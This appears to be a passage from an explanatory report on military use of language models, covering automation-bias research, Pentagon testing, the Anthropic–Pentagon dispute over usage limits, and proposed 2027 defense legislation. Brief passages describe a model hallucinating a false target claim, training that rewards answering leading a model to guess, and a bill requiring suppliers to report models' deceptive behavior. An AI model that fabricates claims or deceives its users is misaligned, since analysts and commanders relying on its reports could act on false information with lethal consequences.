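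There is better evidence on the people who receive the advice. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

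The cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, in trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

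The researchers also concluded that distrust was the more common mistake, since cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have included trials in which a cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with an algorithm's advice, so there were roughly 519 easier rounds with such advice. The researchers analyzed 516 trials, nearly that entire number.

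The experiment still suggests that military education reduces over-trust, though it can't show which part of the education is responsible. The experiment may also make over-trust look rarer than it would be with a language model. The cadets could compare a one-word label with an aircraft in front of them, whereas an officer reading a persuasive paragraph about a distant warehouse often has nothing to compare it with. The researchers did not test what happens when a machine leaves something out.

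Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Switching more often is sensible if the testing was good. But officers may trust a model too much if they hear that it passed its tests and those tests were easier than their actual work.

### From a false statement to a death

A model's false statement can hurt people only if someone or other software acts on it. For example, a model might write that a warehouse holds missile parts when its source document mentioned only machine parts.

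| Step | What could stop the error | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the false statement | The model says it is unsure, or links the claim to the original passage | Its training may have encouraged guessing |
| An analyst puts the claim in a report | The analyst opens the original document | The sentence looks like the true ones around it |
| Staff add the warehouse to a target list | They look for a second source and check the list of protected sites | Other reports may have copied the first one |
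| A lawyer and a commander approve the strike | They ask for the evidence or order a fresh look at the site | They may have little time and see only a summary |
| A crew attacks | The crew sees civilians and breaks off | People inside a building may not be visible |

The third step is especially vulnerable. Once the claim is in a report, another analyst may repeat it in a second report. A model may later find both and describe them as two sources, which makes the original error look confirmed. The only reliable defense is to trace each report back to its first source, which takes time.

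Militaries have less time to choose targets as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks commanders use up their prepared target lists and start demanding more. "Well, how fast can you generate targets?" the official said, describing the pressure.

When a military strikes thousands of targets, even a small error rate and fairly careful reviewers could leave several wrongful strikes. Shoker and Dorsey write that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Suppose that 1% of the target files, or 130, had contained a false statement serious enough to make a strike wrong. If reviewers had accepted the false statements as often as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, about 11 would have got through, or about 24 at the public's rate. The 1% is invented for the example,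 and nobody knows whether the results of an aircraft-recognition test apply to target files.

### Can checking solve the problem?

Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command has said, in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This is the military's usual answer to worries about AI errors, and it is a good one if those humans have the time and information to disagree with the software.

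In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, National Defense University researchers Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that AI filters the information and options that reach commanders. A commander can reject a bad option on the screen but can't easily notice a good one that the software left out. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that incentives, automation bias and opaque software can undermine oversight even when it meets the formal requirement for a human in the loop.

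Sources disagree about how badly this has worked in practice. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reporting that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect", and attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, slower review alone would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had knowingly accepted the risk.

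*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how far language models trust other software, summarizes research which found that an AI system's explanations can make people rely on it too much. Explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. For an analyst, a link to the exact line of the manifest would probably be more useful than three paragraphs of reasoning about it. The same research found that people rely on a system less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, but this takes time, and the military wants AI to save time.

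Making the model more accurate should reduce errors, but it can also lead people to rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one of varying accuracy. An analyst who has checked 200 correct summaries may miss an error in the 201st because they have stopped checking. The more accurate model may still cause fewer errors overall, but its users need a reason to keep checking, such as test cases with known mistakes mixed into their work.

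People also make fatal mistakes without AI, sometimes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A language model could save lives by finding an overlooked note about a school. A fair comparison would therefore give analysts with and without a model the same material and the same amount of time.

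Public evidence for that comparison is hard to find. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon claim that new tools, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. No one has independently verified this, and a faster check isn't necessarily a better one. A model's errors may also spread differently from a person's. A tired analyst makes mistakes in a few reports, but a model that misreads an abbreviation may misread it in every report that contains it.

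### What the Pentagon tests and publishes

The Pentagon does require testing. Its manual on testing AI, DoDM 5000.101, calls for government test data that are independent of the contractor's training data, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy lieutenant (Courtney, 2026). Officials are also adopting "assurance cases", which are structured arguments, backed by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use.

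Testing on independent data matters because a model can do well on familiar examples and fail on new ones. Khlaaf told PBS about an Air Force image-recognition model for targeting whose users believed it was 90% accurate. An Air Force general had said in 2021 that the true figure was more like 25%. A language model could fail in the same way if its developer tested it on tidy reports and analysts then gave it garbled ones.

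Courtney found no joint standard for how much evidence is enough. Each service sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and hostile testing, and doesn't have to accept another service's results. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Directive 3000.09 sets testing rules for autonomous weapons, but they may not cover a model that only advises headquarters staff.

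In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth told officials to make it possible to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney writes that the services routinely need three to six months or more to authorize software. A faster process would have some safety benefit, since newer models often make fewer errors and an old one can stay on a classified network for a long time. But 30 days leaves little time to test a model with its intended users on the kind of material they handle.

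Some of the staff who might catch the remaining errors have left. The Pentagon's center for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a Pentagon report that Shoker and Dorsey cite.

The public sees very little of the results, and the Pentagon has not published error rates even for GenAI.mil. Defense One found "scant evidence" that the department monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgment. A former official told the publication that the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

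The military may not always have the records it needs to measure errors after an operation. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson told Airwars and *The Independent* that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. The case does not appear to have involved a language model. Still, if the military cannot tell which strikes used AI, it cannot compare their error rate with that of other strikes.

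### Would usage restrictions prevent hallucinations?

A usage policy governs what people may do with a model but doesn't affect whether the model's answers are true. Almost any policy would allow reading a ship's manifest, and neither of Anthropic's two limits would have forbidden it, so the false report about the Chinese ship could have happened under the strictest contract in the dispute.

Restrictions can still reduce the harm from false answers by keeping models out of the tasks where errors are most dangerous. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have kept a person in the decision to fire, who might catch Claude's mistake. A ban on using models for any targeting work would go further, but it would also stop the military from using them to check for evidence that a target was chosen by mistake.

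The technical safeguards that companies build into their models are mostly separate from accuracy too. A model might refuse to rank airstrike targets because of the kind of request, or decline to name a warehouse's owner because it doesn't have the information. The Pentagon could ask for fewer refusals of the first kind and still want more of the second. But if a developer rewards a military model for answering as often as possible, the model may learn to guess as well as to comply. The Pentagon proposed the phrase "minimal refusal rates" to OpenAI, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal.

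Contract terms could deal with hallucinations more directly by setting a maximum error rate on the government's own test data, requiring a link from each factual claim to its source, or requiring a record of which model contributed to which report. OpenAI's published testing clause sets no error rate and covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, not an analyst's chatbot.

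## Who should set the limits on military use of AI?

Congress has the best claim to set lasting limits, because a statute can bind both the Pentagon and every AI supplier. It had not passed one by early December 2026. For now, the limits depend on Pentagon policies that officials can rewrite and on contracts with unelected companies. A company's right to turn down military work is hard to dispute, but its claim to control how the military uses a product it has already sold is weaker and depends on the limit's purpose.

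### The case for company limits

Amodei argued that a developer knows how its model behaves and fails, which is a good argument for a limit on autonomous weapons. An aircraft engine maker tells buyers the temperature at which its engines break down, and this is not considered a veto over air operations. But a developer knows its model much better than the missions. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on classified networks, so it could not learn from failures there.

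Anthropic's expertise does not justify its limit on mass surveillance, because the danger there is that Claude would work well. Amodei's objection was political and moral, and an AI company has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. It can still refuse to take part, as other businesses can. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have taken away that choice, but he did not carry out the threat.

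Companies can also act before lawmakers do. Anthropic was defending its two limits in the fall of 2025, and senators introduced bills on the same subjects the following June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the Senate's proposals to the dispute. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have achieved more by getting lawmakers' attention than the limits could have as contract terms.

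Heidy Khlaaf, who is no defender of the Pentagon, objects to companies setting these limits at all. She told The Intercept that it was "worrying" for private corporations to make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". Her objection applies whether a company loosens a model's safeguards or tightens them. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) points to a related conflict of interest, in which industry leaders increasingly help shape policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology they profit from.

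Companies also tend to loosen their rules when there is business to win. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, Google rewrote its principles in 2025, and Anthropic itself gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. Any rule a company keeps covers only its own product. Anthropic's refusal changed which model the military used, but it is much less clear that it changed what the military could do with a model.

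### How unusual are supplier limits?

Software licenses commonly limit use. Under long-standing federal procurement rules, agencies buy commercial software under the same license as the public if it complies with federal law and meets the government's needs. Most of these licenses restrict copying or the number of users, but some also include warnings against dangerous uses. Users of Java, a widely used programming platform, long had to acknowledge that it was not designed for operating nuclear facilities. Anthropic's argument about unreliable weapons resembles that warning.

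Weapons contracts are different, because a company that sells the Pentagon a missile has no say over its targets. Conditions on use are common in the arms trade, but the seller's government imposes them, not the manufacturer. Countries that buy American weapons may use them only for certain purposes, such as legitimate self-defense, and until November 2024 Washington stopped Ukraine from firing American long-range missiles into Russia.

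Arms makers can have a different kind of leverage because they often keep the technical data needed for repairs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft of the annual defense act, has a section on the data the Pentagon needs to maintain its F-35 fighters. A manufacturer can use that leverage to raise prices or delay repairs, but it doesn't claim a right to approve missions.

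The closest precedents involve foreign militaries. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend SpaceX's Starlink internet service to the coast of Crimea so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war, and his refusal prevented the operation. Musk's company has since accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard for Grok.

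In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and the company said it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's rule is very close to Anthropic's limit on surveillance. Such a limit is weak without monitoring, since Microsoft acted only after journalists uncovered the practice, and they would find that much harder on a classified network.

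Suppliers often restrict how customers use software, but they rarely negotiate moral limits on the American military's missions, as Anthropic did. That does not make Anthropic's terms illegitimate, because the Pentagon signed them in 2025 and could have let the contract end.

### What employees have tried

AI companies depend on researchers who can easily find other jobs, which gives their staff some influence over military work. Employees had their clearest success in 2018, when more than 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven. Google did not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it dropped that rule less than seven years later.

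Later protests have achieved less. In 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel an Army contract for augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, refused to withhold technology "from institutions that we have elected in democracies". The contract grew to a potential $22 billion, but the headsets failed for technical reasons, not because of the protest. Toh and Ayoub write that Microsoft never produced an effective prototype and that the Army reassigned the work to the weapons company Anduril.

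In late February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal that same week. Nearly 600 Google employees protested in April, but they did not stop their company's agreement either. Far more had protested in 2018, when Google's workforce was roughly half the size.

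Public protest may have had some effect on OpenAI, which added its two sentences on surveillance on 2 March after days of criticism from inside and outside the industry. But it did not reopen the deal when demonstrators brought mock killer robots to Capitol Hill on 6 March. Employees may have more influence before a company signs, though worries about their reaction did not stop OpenAI's GenAI.mil deal.

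Nobody elected the employees who object to military uses of AI, so their objections have the same weakness as their employers'. Employees are more valuable as witnesses, because an engineer with a security clearance may be the only person outside the government who sees a breach of the limits. That engineer cannot lawfully describe classified work in public, so an open letter is not a way to report the breach.

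### The case for the Pentagon

Hegseth and Michael base their case on democracy. Voters cannot remove Dario Amodei, but they choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and an officer who breaks the law of war can face a court-martial.

There is also a good practical argument against company limits. The Pentagon has classified-network agreements with eight companies. If each company added its own limits, a commander would have to check which model was running to know what it could be asked to do, and the limits might change with the next model. The commander also needs to be sure that no supplier can stop an operation halfway through, as the Starlink case shows.

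But that last worry is about remote control more than contract terms. Musk could refuse Ukraine because SpaceX ran the network, while Anthropic had no such control over an installed copy of Claude.

The democratic argument depends on voters and legislators finding out what the military does. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon often hides basic facts about its AI from Congress and the public, including which types of systems it is adopting and whether they are safe. Its inventories of AI systems are secret, though unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. They also question whether the Pentagon itself can always get the data it needs to monitor companies' proprietary systems. Toh and Ayoub wrote for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, but the Minab school strike supports their concern. If officials held back the findings on the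 strike until after the November elections, as they reportedly planned, Americans voted without the information they needed to hold anyone responsible.

The Pentagon can also relax its own rules and cut the staff who check that people follow them. Toh and Ayoub write that it has sharply reduced its efforts to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its independent operational testing office by two-thirds. The argument for letting commanders decide would be stronger if someone independent could still tell them when a system doesn't work.

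### What a statute could do

A statute would solve some problems that contracts cannot. A company that refused a prohibited use would not lose the business to a rival, and the defense secretary could not waive the prohibition unless Congress allowed it. "Any lawful use" clauses would make the statute more effective, because any use Congress banned would immediately fall outside every contract with such a clause.

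Congress could also take the Pentagon's side and forbid suppliers to add their own limits. Even a statute that strictly limited military use would be hard to enforce on classified networks, because courts rarely hear cases about them and legislators depend on the Pentagon for information.

Support for legal limits extends beyond Anthropic's allies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in June that a human must remain the "final decider", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. In October, Allison McManus of the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank that published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, called for putting such rules in the annual defense act.

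### The defense bill for 2027

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy and authorize spending, so AI rules have a much better chance of passing in it than in a separate bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 version 18 to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Liang reports that the version's AI rules largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the rules.

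The committee kept the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but made it more concrete. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. AI would be forbidden from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

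A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The false report about the Chinese ship was a near miss, but the repository would include it only if the rules cover an analyst's chatbot. Records of target selection could also help investigators establish what software contributed to a strike, which remains unclear for the Minab strike.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, Liang writes, so it was not trying to slow the military down. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill also directs the Pentagon to prepare for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed".

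Bloomberg Law reported that the bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, while Liang called its surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills. Both can be right, because a ban can be broad but define few of its terms, which leaves government lawyers room to interpret it. Critics of OpenAI's contract raised the same problem with the words "surveillance" and "tracking". Neither Bloomberg Law nor Liang mentions a rule on suppliers' usage terms, so the Pentagon could apparently keep requiring "any lawful use".

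Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the House version separately orders updates to the Pentagon's policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Those updates would limit the Pentagon less than the Senate's rules if the Pentagon could decide what the new policy required. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interpreted both versions as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disagreements about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers.

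Congress has moved slowly on the 2027 defense authorization bill. On 14 July a motion to take up the Senate's version failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text, the only Senate version still available for comparison.

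The U.S. House of Representatives draft, dated 8 December, refers to a joint explanatory statement, so it is probably a compromise between the chambers. Its title on research and testing covers autonomy in unmanned ships and data security for AI systems, but has no general rules for autonomous weapons. If the negotiators kept the Senate's rules, they put them in another title. The draft still had to pass both chambers and go to the president.

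### The stricter bills

Senators introduced several bills in early June. Mark Kelly proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and the Armed Services Committee used substantial parts of it. Two other Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, wanted to go further with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* and the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Those two bills went to the same committee, and neither had become law by early December.

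| | Committee's defense bill | Gillibrand's bill | Schiff's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed, with human judgment, testing and senior review | Banned except for listed uses, unless Congress approves a particular system | Allowed, if a designated commander is accountable and keeps control |
| Surveillance with AI | Broad ban on monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the US | Bans identifying, tracking, scoring or compiling files on Americans at home, with exceptions | Bans tracking people in the US without a court order or other legal authority, and buying Americans' personal data from brokers |
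| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch | AI may not launch or select targets | A human must stay in the chain of decisions |
| Suppliers and their staff | No rule on usage terms reported | Suppliers must report security incidents and worrying model behavior | Whistleblower protections for people who develop or use military AI |

Gillibrand's bill would turn both of Anthropic's limits into law and go beyond them. An intelligence agency could not use AI to match purchased phone records to named Americans and map their routines, except in cases such as a specific, credible threat to a military base. The Pentagon would have to explain to Congress why a weapon with more human control could not do the job before fielding a drone that hunts tanks on its own. Congress would then vote on a resolution naming the system and its missions, and any approval would expire after three years.

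The bill also covers software that only recommends targets, as Maven does. A senior official would have to approve it in writing, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before its first use. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report stolen or tampered models and seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities or deceptive behavior. These reporting rules would deal with the Pentagon's fear of hidden flaws in a model without blacklisting the company that made it. The bill leaves open whether a supplier may set its own usage limits.

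Schiff's proposal focused on responsibility and would hold the highest-ranking officer in command of a system accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI had contributed. It would bar a drone that lost contact with its operator from choosing new targets. Its whistleblower procedures might also give an engineer who sees a breach on a classified network a lawful way to report it.

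But the exceptions in Schiff's bill could weaken it. They exempt "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from several sections, including the one on surveillance. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a model compiling profiles of Americans is such a system. A court would probably resist that reading, because the surveillance section expressly covers intelligence analysis, but better drafting would remove the doubt.

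Missile defense was hard to address in these bills, as it had been in Anthropic's talks. Schiff's bill would exempt systems used only against incoming missiles and other munitions when there is no time for a person to approve each shot and no one is likely to be hurt. The main exception in Gillibrand's bill covers the defense of particular sites, ships and aircraft, so Golden Dome, which is meant to protect the whole country, might need separate approval. Michael was right that such exceptions are hard to write, but legislators can at least debate them in public and apply the same ones to every supplier.

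### What Trump and Xi said

American law would not bind China, which supporters of faster military AI often cite as the reason to avoid limits. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

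Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Taken literally, Bessent's version is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which does not always require a person in the loop. He may have meant only that a person must be involved at some point, such as when a commander launches the weapon. Without a written text, neither government can be sure what the other thinks it promised.

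In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to a narrower commitment, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included it in its written summary of their meeting. A commitment covering all military decisions would be much harder to verify, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval.
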